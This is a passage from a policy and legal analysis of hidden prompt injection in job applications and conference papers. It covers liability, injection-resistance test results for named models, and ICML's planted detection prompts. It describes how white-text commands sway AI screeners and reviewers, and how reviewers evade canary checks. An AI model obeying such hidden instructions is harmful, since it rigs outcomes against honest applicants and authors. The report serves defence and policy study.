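| California civil rights regulations | In force since October 2025 | Sue for discrimination only |
| California privacy regulations | Employers must comply by 1 January 2027 | Complain to a regulator, but not sue |

The AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley dates to 24 July, came into force six days before then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. An employer whose tool was manipulated in 2026 therefore hasn't broken these duties, even if it didn't supervise the tool.

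Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who has only a few minutes per vacancy and is not allowed to depart from the ranking would not meet that standard.

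Article 26 also requires an employer that controls the input data to ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The rule seems aimed mainly at unsuitable data, but a regulator could argue that a command to the AI isn't relevant to assessing a candidate, and that an employer that runs its own upload page controls the input data. Of the employer's duties, this one may come closest to requiring a scan for hidden text. The system's provider bears the separate security duty.

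Two other duties would help a rival investigate. Employers must tell candidates that they are using a high-risk system, and must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the rival learns of the trick a year later, the logs may be gone. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it's unclear whether applicants have to wait until December 2027 to use it. None of these provisions gives the rival a right to compensation. A regulator can fine an employer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the rival wouldn't receive any of it.

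The GDPR already applies and allows claims for compensation. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent and decisions necessary for entering into a contract, but an employer relying on either must still let the applicant obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

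An employer may reply that a recruiter made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this kind of argument in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A ranking that a recruiter accepts without checking looks similar to such a score. A recruiter who reads the résumés and sometimes departs from the ranking would probably take the decision outside Article 22.

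The rival could ask the employer for their own data and for an explanation of how the tool had used it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The same court held that such an explanation must be intelligible and must cover the procedure actually applied. The rival would probably get their own score, but they wouldn't normally get the winning applicant's résumé, because it is someone else's personal data. Even a full and accurate explanation might therefore not reveal the hidden text.

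To win compensation, the rival has to show that the employer broke the GDPR and that the breach caused the loss. If the breach was the lack of human review, the employer could argue that a reviewer wouldn't have seen the white text either. The rival could answer that a reviewer would have noticed that the top-ranked candidate was weaker, judging by the visible text.

The rival might also be able to rely on the GDPR's security rules, which require appropriate protection against unlawful alteration of personal data. The rival's rank is arguably personal data, and the hidden prompt changed it, but whether a rigged ranking counts as altered data is an open question. In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that an organisation must prove its security was appropriate, and isn't excused just because an outsider attacked it. A security claim is still probably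 the rival's best chance of compensation from a private employer, because it doesn't depend on discrimination or a general duty to select carefully. The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22, but people can still ask for human intervention and contest significant automated decisions.

California's civil rights regulations make clear that employers can be liable for discrimination through automated tools, and require them to keep the related records for four years. That is much more useful to someone gathering evidence than the six months required by the AI Act. The regulations don't create a claim for an applicant who lost to someone who cheated, though the records might show what happened.

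California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, including in hiring. They require covered businesses to give notice before using it, offer an opt-out in some cases, and explain its use on request. An employer can avoid these duties if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. That is a good definition of human review, and the recruiter who merely accepted the top name wouldn't meet it. But the state privacy agency and the attorney general enforce these rules, and the rival can't sue under them.

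Some of the best-known rules on hiring software wouldn't detect manipulation. New York City requires an annual independent bias audit, which compares results across groups. A tool could pass while following every hidden command, as long as the applicants who hid them were spread evenly across those groups. Mills also reports that a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective".

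### What the employer can do to the injector

Before hiring, an employer can reject an applicant who hid text. It doesn't have to prove fraud or show that the trick worked, because it generally needs no reason to turn someone down. But it must treat similar cases alike. An employer that excuses hidden keywords from young applicants and rejects older ones for the same thing would risk an age discrimination claim.

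If an employer discovers the hidden prompt after hiring the applicant, its options depend on the country. In nearly all US states an employer can dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason, unless a contract or a specific law prevents it. In Great Britain most employees can't claim ordinary unfair dismissal until they have two years' service, a requirement that will fall to six months in January 2027. An employee with enough service could argue that dismissal is too harsh for hiding a list of genuine skills. In Germany an employer that was fraudulently deceived into an employment contract can contest it within a year of discovering the deception. If the employee has already been working, the contract normally ends only for the future, so they keep the pay they have earned.

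An employer can easily justify any of these steps if the applicant claimed a false qualification. Many application forms warn that false information may lead to dismissal, but that warning doesn't cover a command to the AI that makes no false claim. Few employers seem to have published terms that mention hidden text, whereas conferences such as ICML have specific rules against it.

A signed declaration that the file contains no hidden text would help a prosecutor prove fraud and would also close this gap. The employer should ask for it on the upload page, before applicants submit the file, and state the consequences of a false declaration. The declaration should cover only hidden text intended for software, because otherwise an applicant could violate it by using a badly made template.

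Dismissing the injector doesn't give the rival the job, and a private employer usually has no legal duty to reopen the competition. The employer could still offer the rival the next suitable vacancy, or at least an interview. That would take little effort and correct some of the harm, but the rival can't insist on it.

### When the invisible text is innocent

An employer that checks for hidden text will find some that nobody meant to hide, such as stray watermarks or unusually formatted headers and footers. Based on figures from Zhang and colleagues, their rule-based detector raises about one false alarm for every 560 résumés. At that rate, an employer with 250 applicants would have about a one in three chance of wrongly flagging at least one, and an employer with 100,000 applications a year would wrongly flag nearly 180 people. If the larger employer rejected them all automatically, it would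 harm more people than many injectors could, and most of those rejected would never learn why.

The large employer could reduce this risk cheaply by running the image-based detector on the roughly 1,300 files that the first detector flagged. At about 1.3 cents per résumé, this second check would cost about $17. When both detectors flag a file they are almost always right, which is a good reason to look closely at it. But the second would fail to confirm about a quarter of the real cases that the first had found, so disagreement between them isn't a good reason to ignore a file.

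Neither detector can identify who put the text there. An applicant may have paid a résumé writer, downloaded a template, or applied through a recruitment agency that edited the file. Scanned documents often contain an invisible, searchable layer of text, which is harmless if it matches the visible page. A blind applicant may be especially likely to miss a stray line, because a screen reader can read white text aloud like any other text. Rejecting that applicant automatically could lead to a disability claim, which has a much clearer legal basis than any claim the rival can bring.

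False flags would do more harm if they followed applicants from one employer to the next. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a California case filed in January 2026, the plaintiffs argue that a vendor's applicant profiles and scores raise issues under consumer-reporting law, according to Mills. US law generally lets people see and dispute the information in their consumer reports. If the plaintiffs win, a vendor that told several employers that an applicant had cheated might have to let the applicant see and dispute the accusation.

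Before deciding whether anyone cheated, the employer can protect the other applicants by removing the hidden text, rescoring the visible résumé and using the corrected ranking. It can then show the applicant the passage and ask where it came from before imposing any penalty. For three or four flagged files per vacancy, this would take a recruiter perhaps an hour. An applicant would lose nothing if the hidden text was part of an old watermark, but would have to explain a hidden claim to a licence they didn't hold.

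## When are the developer and the vendor responsible?

A vendor could check résumés for hidden text for all its customers, so that each employer doesn't have to. The vendor and the developer also probably knew more about the danger than the employer did. But the vendor and the developer control different things, so a hidden prompt can succeed when only one of them was careless, or when neither was.

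### What each company controls

The developer can train the model to treat instructions inside a document as text to assess. It can also measure how often this fails and publish the results. But it usually doesn't know which customers use the model to rank job applicants, and it never sees the original résumé if the vendor sends only the extracted text.

The vendor chooses the model, how the software extracts the text it reads, and how the prompt separates the applicant's words from the instructions. The vendor can also compare the visible page with the extracted text, and have the software sort each résumé into fixed fields before ranking it, which leaves a hidden instruction very little chance of affecting the result.

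Training a better model does almost nothing against data injection, which is by far the more common kind of hidden text in résumés. A model that ignored every hidden instruction would still count a hidden list of skills. Only someone with the original file, usually the vendor or the employer, can tell that the list was hidden.

Both the developer and the vendor can reduce instruction injection. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same hidden instruction mostly failed with GPT-5.4 but usually worked with Gemini 3 Flash. A vendor's choice of model therefore affects security, even if the vendor chooses on price alone. When a reviewer uploads a manuscript to a chatbot, the developer controls both the model and the software that reads the file.

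### How well current models resist

In a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, people made 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Gray Swan has also built a benchmark from its competitions, using 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, gives results on that benchmark. The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

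| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | – | – | 24–53% |

OpenAI's models have improved more slowly, by the company's own measurements. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in August GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of indirect ones. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, a failure rate of 2.87%, though the two tests may not be identical.

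Cheap models matter more for screening because vendors process documents in bulk. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. If other developers make the same improvement, vendors will have less excuse for using a model that is easy to manipulate.

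Newer models aren't better in every way, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for companies that build on the model, lists pasted text in users' messages among the changes they may need to handle. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot creates that kind of message, as do some simple screening tools.

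A fixed set of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. For Fable 5.1, Gray Swan used an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. It had 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded in 57% of attempts, or 13% with Anthropic's extra scanning of incoming content turned on. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers rarely know the target so well or get so many tries.

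In that test, every successful attack recorded against Fable 5.1 actually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers instead when a safety filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Most résumés would never trigger the filter, though a security engineer's might. A vendor that chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance could do little about the switch, so the developer is mainly responsible for that weakness.

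These tests mostly measure whether a model takes a harmful action, such as sending private data to a stranger. An AI evaluator that a hidden prompt has tricked into giving a résumé 90 instead of 70 is doing its normal job badly, which is harder for the model or a safety filter to recognise. None of the injection tests in the Fable 5.1 card involved scoring documents, so a vendor can't cite them as proof that its screening tool is safe.

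### From one attempt to thousands of résumés

If each hidden order succeeds with probability *p*, and *n* documents contain one, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

About one in 1,400 of the résumés Zhang and colleagues studied contained a hidden instruction. The next table combines that figure with GPT-6 Sol's failure rate and Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt. The two models' rates come from different tests, neither of which involved résumés, so the table only shows how the numbers grow.

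| | One vacancy | Large employer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés a year | 250 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Résumés with a hidden order | 0.18 | 71 | 7,100 |
| Expected successes at 2.87% | 0.005 | 2 | 205 |
| Expected successes at 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.07 | 7 |

At the higher rate, an employer filling one vacancy would have about a 1 in 200 chance of a successful manipulation. The large employer would have an 87% chance of at least one a year at that rate, and a 7% chance at the lower rate. The vendor should expect successful manipulations every year at either rate, so it can't treat manipulation as a remote possibility, even if each of its customers reasonably could.

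The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't quite true. Injectors copy from one another, as the identical prompts on Lin's list suggest. A wording that works against a vendor's tool will probably work for most people who copy it until the vendor notices, while every copy of a wording that doesn't work will fail. The average number of successes may be the same, but they come in clusters, and one popular template could affect many vacancies in a month.

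The programmer Willison (2025) rejects the argument that a defence is worthwhile if it works 99% of the time. Properly used, the standard protection against SQL injection works every time, and he thinks nobody could safely use databases if it failed 1% of the time. His argument is convincing for an AI agent with access to someone's email, where an attacker can keep trying and one success may expose everything. It is less convincing for a résumé screener, because an applicant usually gets one try and no feedback, and a success affects one vacancy. Cutting 7,100 successful manipulations to 71 would spare thousands of rival applicants, though 71 would still lose out.

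### Can an unsolved flaw be a breach of care?

In December 2025, David C's article for the NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, warned that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared the problem to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Newer results are more encouraging, but they don't overturn this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In the later Anthropic tests, with 110 scenarios, attacks on the same model succeeded 2.09% of the time without the product's extra safeguards and never with them. The best result therefore came from a product with several layers of defence, which a vendor building its own product on the model may not have.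 In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on every provider's leading models, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has achieved.

Negligence law requires reasonable care, and no reasonable developer could train a perfectly resistant model today. A vendor or developer is therefore not careless just because it fails to fix a flaw that nobody can fix. But it can still take other precautions, such as warning customers, testing its product, watching for attacks, or declining to sell it for some uses.

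The English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951) shows the limits of this argument. A cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside a ground, and the House of Lords held that the club wasn't negligent, because balls had reached the road only about six times in 30 years. Lord Reid added that the difficulty of preventing the danger was no excuse, and that a club shouldn't play on a ground at all if it couldn't do so without creating a substantial risk. The NCSC gives similar advice about language models. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, it said that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

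Critics of vendors could argue that it is careless to sell a tool for judging documents when the underlying model is known to be vulnerable to hidden prompts. Applicants, authors and litigants all have a reason to influence the result, so the vendor can't claim that it expected only honest documents. This argument is stronger against a vendor that sells a résumé screener than against a developer that sells a general model. But if the remaining risk is small, the known flaw alone doesn't make selling the tool careless. Human recruiters make mistakes too, and a tool that hidden prompts sway once in thousands of vacancies might still rank people more fairly than a tired recruiter.

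The main weakness in a vendor's defense is that hidden text is much easier to deal with than prompt injection in general. At the costs Zhang and colleagues reported, it would cost about $2,400 to check 10 million résumés with their cheaper detector and then check the flagged files with the more expensive one. Someone would still have to review the doubtful files, which would cost far more, but the vendor could pass those to the employer with a warning. A vendor can't easily call scanning impractical when hireEZ already does it. Even if most other vendors didn't scan, that might not be an excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not equipping their tugs with radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs had them.

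A vendor that skips a cheap scan for hidden prompts, or promises resistance it hasn't tested, is probably careless. A vendor that scans, tests its own product and tells customers what can still go wrong has probably taken reasonable care, even if a clever hidden prompt gets through. A developer that reports its model's failure rates honestly has an even better defence, but it would lose much of that defence if it marketed the model for ranking applicants without testing that use.

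The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users, who can learn to spot a scam but can't repair a model. The objection is even stronger for AI evaluators, because the person who loses the job isn't a user of the tool, and no training would have helped them avoid the loss.

### What the EU's product liability rules cover

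Under product liability, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) updates these rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use online. A tool the employer was using before that date generally falls outside the new rules unless someone substantially modifies it later.

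Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how people will foreseeably use the product and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. As long as the manufacturer controls the software through updates, it can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. For example, a vendor that sold a screener in 2027 and ignored new attacks for two years couldn't defend itself by arguing that the screener was safe when sold.

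The lack of a known fix for prompt injection isn't a defence. Article 11 excuses a manufacturer if the state of scientific and technical knowledge meant that nobody could have discovered the defect. Prompt injection is well known in the industry, so that defence would fail. An English court reached a similar result under the old EU rules in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus but couldn't tell which. The court held that the blood was defective and that the defence didn't cover a known risk, even an unavoidable one. Some later English judges have disagreed with the court's refusal to consider whether a risk was avoidable, so it's uncertain how courts would treat a model whose remaining failures nobody can prevent.

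The developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component, since the vendor builds its tool around the developer's model. But a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. A developer could use this defence if the vendor had joined the résumé to its instructions with nothing to separate them, but not easily if the vendor had followed the developer's guidance and the model obeyed the hidden text anyway.

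In the care home example, where the screening tool treated an unqualified nurse as licensed, an injured patient could sue the vendor under these rules. The patient would have to prove that the tool was defective, which would be easier if the vendor had sold it to verify licences than if it had sold it only to rank applicants. The vendor would answer that the nurse lied and the home failed to check the licence. Under Article 13, neither fact would reduce what the vendor owes the patient, because a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also caused the damage. The vendor would have to pay the patient and then try to recover some of the money from the nurse or the home.

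This looks promising for the rival in the invented case, since the vendor couldn't hide behind the applicant who cheated. The difficulty is Article 6, which lists the kinds of damage that count:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

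The Directive's list of harms that can be compensated doesn't include a lost job, a lower grade or a rejected paper. The introductory text removes most of the doubt by saying that purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination shouldn't trigger liability by themselves. The employer can't claim the cost of a bad hire either, because only natural persons, not companies, can claim.

The rival's $60,000 loss does not fit the listed categories for illness or corrupted data. If the rejection caused a diagnosed depression, the illness would count, and so would earnings lost because of it. But the $60,000 comes from not getting the job, and the rival would have lost it even in perfect health. Even if the manipulated ranking is corrupted data, the loss would not count, because the employer used the ranking for professional purposes.

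The Directive doesn't prevent claims under other national rules, which vary a lot. Under France's civil code, people must pay for damage caused by their fault, with no general exception for economic loss, and French courts compensate people for losing a real chance of a benefit. A rival who could prove that the vendor was careless would therefore have a much better claim in France than in Germany, where the ordinary rule on negligence doesn't protect purely financial interests. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

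### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the system must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. A line of white text that tells a screener to rank someone first seems to be such an input.

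As with computer misuse, an invitation to submit a résumé probably doesn't cover commands to the software, so an applicant who includes them is probably an "unauthorised third party", though a vendor could argue that the invitation makes the applicant authorised. Data injection is less clear, since a false skill deceives the system without exploiting any weakness in how it handles instructions. But an applicant who hides a list of skills does exploit another weakness, the gap between what a person sees and what the software reads.

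The word "appropriate" means Article 15 doesn't require perfect resistance. The Act also requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A vendor that knows hidden text can sway its tool would have to tell its customers. An employer that ignored such a warning would be in a weaker position than one whose vendor had not disclosed the problem.

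These duties fall on the system's provider, usually the vendor. The model's supplier must give the provider the information and technical help it needs, under a written agreement. An employer can itself become the provider, for example by using a general-purpose chatbot to select job applicants. It would then have both the provider's duties and the deployer's.

Like the employer's duties under the Act, these start in December 2027 and don't entitle the rival to compensation, but a breach could help in a claim under other rules. Under the product liability directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. This might help the injured patient, but not the rival, because the directive doesn't cover the rival's kind of damage.

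### England and the United States

In early 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes guidance on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft statement about liability for AI harms. In the taskforce's view, existing law, mainly contract and negligence, can deal with these harms without making the AI system itself liable. The statement isn't binding, but courts have cited the taskforce's earlier work on digital assets.

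The rival has little recourse under existing law. The vendor can resist a negligence claim for the same reason as the recruiter, that the loss is purely financial. It has also had less to do with the rival than the recruiter has, and the developer has had less still. England's product liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, also excludes purely economic loss, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers software that isn't part of a physical product.

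Most US states have a similar barrier, which lawyers call the economic loss rule. Claimants have had some success persuading courts to treat AI software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead after a teenager's suicide. But that case involved a death, so the economic loss rule did not block the claims.

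California law may give the rival an exception. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor working for an airport's owner finished a renovation late, and a restaurant in the building lost business. The state's Supreme Court let the restaurant sue the contractor, although they had no contract with each other, because the work was meant to affect the restaurant and the loss was foreseeable. A screening tool is also meant to affect applicants, and a rigged ranking will foreseeably deprive one of them of a job. But the contractor knew which restaurant its work would affect, while a vendor affects millions of applicants it can't identify. California's courts have also applied the exception cautiously since *J'Aire*. Discrimination claims like the one in *Mobley* avoid the problem, but only for people who can show discrimination.

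Even when the rival can't act, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring cases against companies that make misleading claims about their products. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a tool for spotting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general writing. A vendor would run a similar risk if it relied on a developer's test of something else to advertise a screener as immune to hidden prompts.

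### How contracts pass the loss to the customer

The employer has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the developer. These contracts largely determine who bears the cost of a bad hire, and they usually favour the seller.

OpenAI's terms of use for individuals that took effect in December 2024 make users responsible for checking that output is accurate and suitable for their purpose, with human review where appropriate. They forbid using output about a person to make decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, including decisions about employment and education. They limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Organisations that use the service under these terms must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone else sues over their use of it. A recruiter who uses a personal ChatGPT account to screen résumés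 therefore breaks the terms even if none contains a hidden prompt, and on a free account could recover at most $100 from OpenAI.

Business terms are less one-sided, but they also protect the developer. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms make the customer responsible for deciding whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them, and generally cap each side's liability at the fees for the previous 12 months. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, education and law without human review. That rule is sensible, but OpenAI could also cite it if a vendor complains about a manipulated ranking that nobody checked.

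Liability caps based on fees shrink with each step away from the employer. Suppose an employer pays its vendor $20,000 a year, and the vendor pays the developer $3,000 for the employer's share of the model's use. The tool follows a hidden instruction, and the employer spends $45,000 on dismissing the applicant and recruiting again. If both contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, the employer can recover at most $20,000 from the vendor, which can recover at most $3,000 from the developer. The employer is left with $25,000 of the loss, the vendor with $17,000 and the developer with $3,000. The employer may recover less, because it must first prove that the vendor broke the contract, which is hard when the contract provides the service "as is".

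The law limits these clauses in some cases. Under England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't rely on its standard terms to limit liability for negligence unless the limit is reasonable. US courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, though many refuse to do so for fraud or gross negligence. Article 15 of the EU's product liability directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. Banning a certain use may not protect the manufacturer if it could foresee that people would ignore the ban.

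These contracts don't bind the rival, who never agreed to any cap. That helps the rival only if they have a claim against the vendor or developer.

A large employer can negotiate better terms. It could require the vendor to compare visible text with extracted text, to test the finished product rather than quote the developer's results, and to keep the records needed for a rerun. It could also ask for a higher liability cap when the vendor has skipped an agreed check, and to be told quickly if the vendor finds that a hidden prompt has changed another customer's rankings. A small employer that buys its tool online will probably have to accept the standard terms, but before paying for a year it can still ask whether the vendor scans for hidden text.

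## How do conferences and journals divide responsibility between authors and reviewers?

Conferences and journals rely mainly on their own rules, because authors who lose out because of a manipulated review could rarely prove a financial loss. These rules generally make authors responsible for what they submit and reviewers for what they write.

### What the rules forbid

ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS all banned hidden prompts in 2026, and a prompt breaks their rules even if it doesn't work. Whether it works matters only at ICLR, where the collusion rule makes the reviewer responsible along with the authors if the prompt produces a positive review.

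ICML has the harshest penalty and can reject every paper by anyone who co-wrote the offending one. It also keeps a list of people who broke its ethics rules and may share their names with other conferences and journals that ask. The NeurIPS handbook prohibits hidden prompts without naming a specific penalty. Its general penalties for ethics violations include informing a researcher's university and revoking a paper's publication status, even after the conference.

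The rules for ICLR 2027 are less explicit about authors. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires them to disclose how they used AI but doesn't mention hidden prompts. Hiding a prompt is probably still a violation, because the 2026 ban was based on the conference's code of ethics, which still applies.

The new rules are stricter for reviewers. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who uses AI to write or edit a review must also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the AI. This could expose a hidden prompt, because the organisers could see that a lukewarm assessment had become a glowing review. ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between the two as misrepresentation by the reviewer, who may have all their own papers rejected. That seems fair even if hidden text caused the change, since the reviewer could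 have noticed the change just by rereading the final version.

| Conference | Rule on authors' hidden prompts | Rule on reviewers' use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Forbids any attempt | Bans AI for some reviewers and limits it for others |
| ICLR 2026 | Treats an attempt as attempted collusion | Allows AI if reviewers disclose it and protect confidentiality |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Forbids any attempt | Allows only the conference's own tool, on certain papers |
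| ICLR 2027 | Has no specific rule, but the code of ethics applies | Allows limited use with disclosure and a self-written assessment |

### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

ICML assigned each 2026 reviewer to one of two policies. Policy A banned AI, except for inadvertent use in ordinary tools such as spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use AI to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own writing, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or write the review. The tool also had to protect the paper's privacy. Under both policies, ICML made reviewers fully responsible for everything in their reviews.

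Every reviewer under Policy A had chosen it or said either policy was acceptable, so they had little reason to complain about the ban itself.

ICML's organisers hid a prompt in the PDF of every submission to detect AI use in reviews. The prompt instructed any AI model that read the PDF to include two phrases in its review. ICML explains that the organisers picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. When the check flagged a review by someone under Policy A, a person read it to make sure the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden text.

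Because the organisers chose the phrases at random, they could calculate how often an honest review would match by chance. If an honest review happens to contain *k* of the 170,000 phrases, the probability that it contains both of those chosen for that paper is roughly

(*k* / 170,000)²

If *k* is 10, the chance of a false match for one honest review is about 1 in 290 million. Across 40,000 honest reviews, the chance of at least one false match would be about 1 in 7,000. ICML calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging at least one Policy A review. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate because it covers the whole set of tests.

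That is very strong evidence, but it only rules out coincidence. A match shows that an AI model read the paper and that some of the model's words ended up in the review. The reviewer might still have read the paper carefully and used AI only to tidy up some notes. Policy A forbade that too, but it would be a much less serious breach than letting a chatbot judge the paper.

ICML's organisers found 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1% of all reviews, written by 506 people. They deleted those reviews, and removed the 51 worst offenders from the reviewer pool along with all their reviews. Each paper needed a "reciprocal reviewer", usually one of its authors, who reviewed other papers in return for the reviews it received. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because those papers' reciprocal reviewers had broken the ban.

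Of the 506 people caught, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. The other 108 lost their reviews but no papers. The penalty for the same conduct could therefore differ depending on whether someone was listed as a paper's reciprocal reviewer.

Many other Policy A reviewers who used AI probably went undetected. In ICML's tests, most AI models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the AI's text. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of Policy A reviewers admitted to using AI (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). If half of ICML's 17,000 reviewers worked under Policy A, the organisers caught only about 6% of that group. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the survey also counted uses that leave no trace in a review, such as asking a chatbot to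 explain a theorem.

Policy B reviewers broke their rules even more often: 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use. The detection prompts couldn't prove these violations, because a telltale phrase might have come from permitted polishing. ICML punished only Policy A reviewers on the basis of such phrases.

ICML also assigned some reviewers and papers to the two policies at random. The assigned policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions, although reviews under Policy B were 5.5–7% longer. Many reviewers in the "no AI" group used AI anyway, which makes the comparison less informative. Still, it provides no evidence that banning AI changed which papers were accepted, so ICML's penalties are easier to justify as enforcing a promise than as a response to measurable harm.

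Other conferences have used weaker evidence. ICLR (2026) ran two AI-text detectors on more than 75,000 reviews. When both classified a review as entirely AI-generated, it notified the area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees a group of papers. The area chair then decided whether the review was poor, which is a sensible way to use an unreliable test. NeurIPS used a detector much more harshly in its 2026 position paper track, rejecting 178 submissions (18.4%) for breaking its rules on AI writing. The organisers first ran several checks for false positives. Even so, a detector has to infer AI use from the text itself, whereas ICML looked for phrases it had planted.

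### Should innocent co-authors lose their papers?

ICML can reject a paper for a hidden prompt even if only one of its authors knew about it. This is hard on the co-authors who didn't know, but they would have shared the benefit if the prompt had worked, and organisers can't reject one author's share of a paper. If only the author responsible were punished, a group could also easily blame whichever author had least to lose. Still, some co-authors really don't know. According to the Blog of the APA, the researcher who compared hidden prompts to hot sauce hadn't told their co-authors, and the paper was rejected although no explicit rule banned the practice.

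The rule is much harder to defend when it leads to the rejection of other papers. Suppose a doctoral student hides a prompt in a paper written with a supervisor, who has eight more papers at the same conference, each with two other students. ICML could reject all nine, so 16 students might lose their papers because of one they had never seen. Large groups could lose even more papers. ICLR lets one person be an author on up to 20 submissions in 2027.

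Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, explain that the policy puts extra responsibility on group leaders, whether or not they knew about the abuse. They urge leaders to be vigilant and to work closely with all their co-authors. This resembles the case for vicarious liability, because a supervisor chooses the team, gains from its papers and can tell everyone not to hide prompts. Supervisors can also check the source file, where text that is invisible on the page is usually easy to find.

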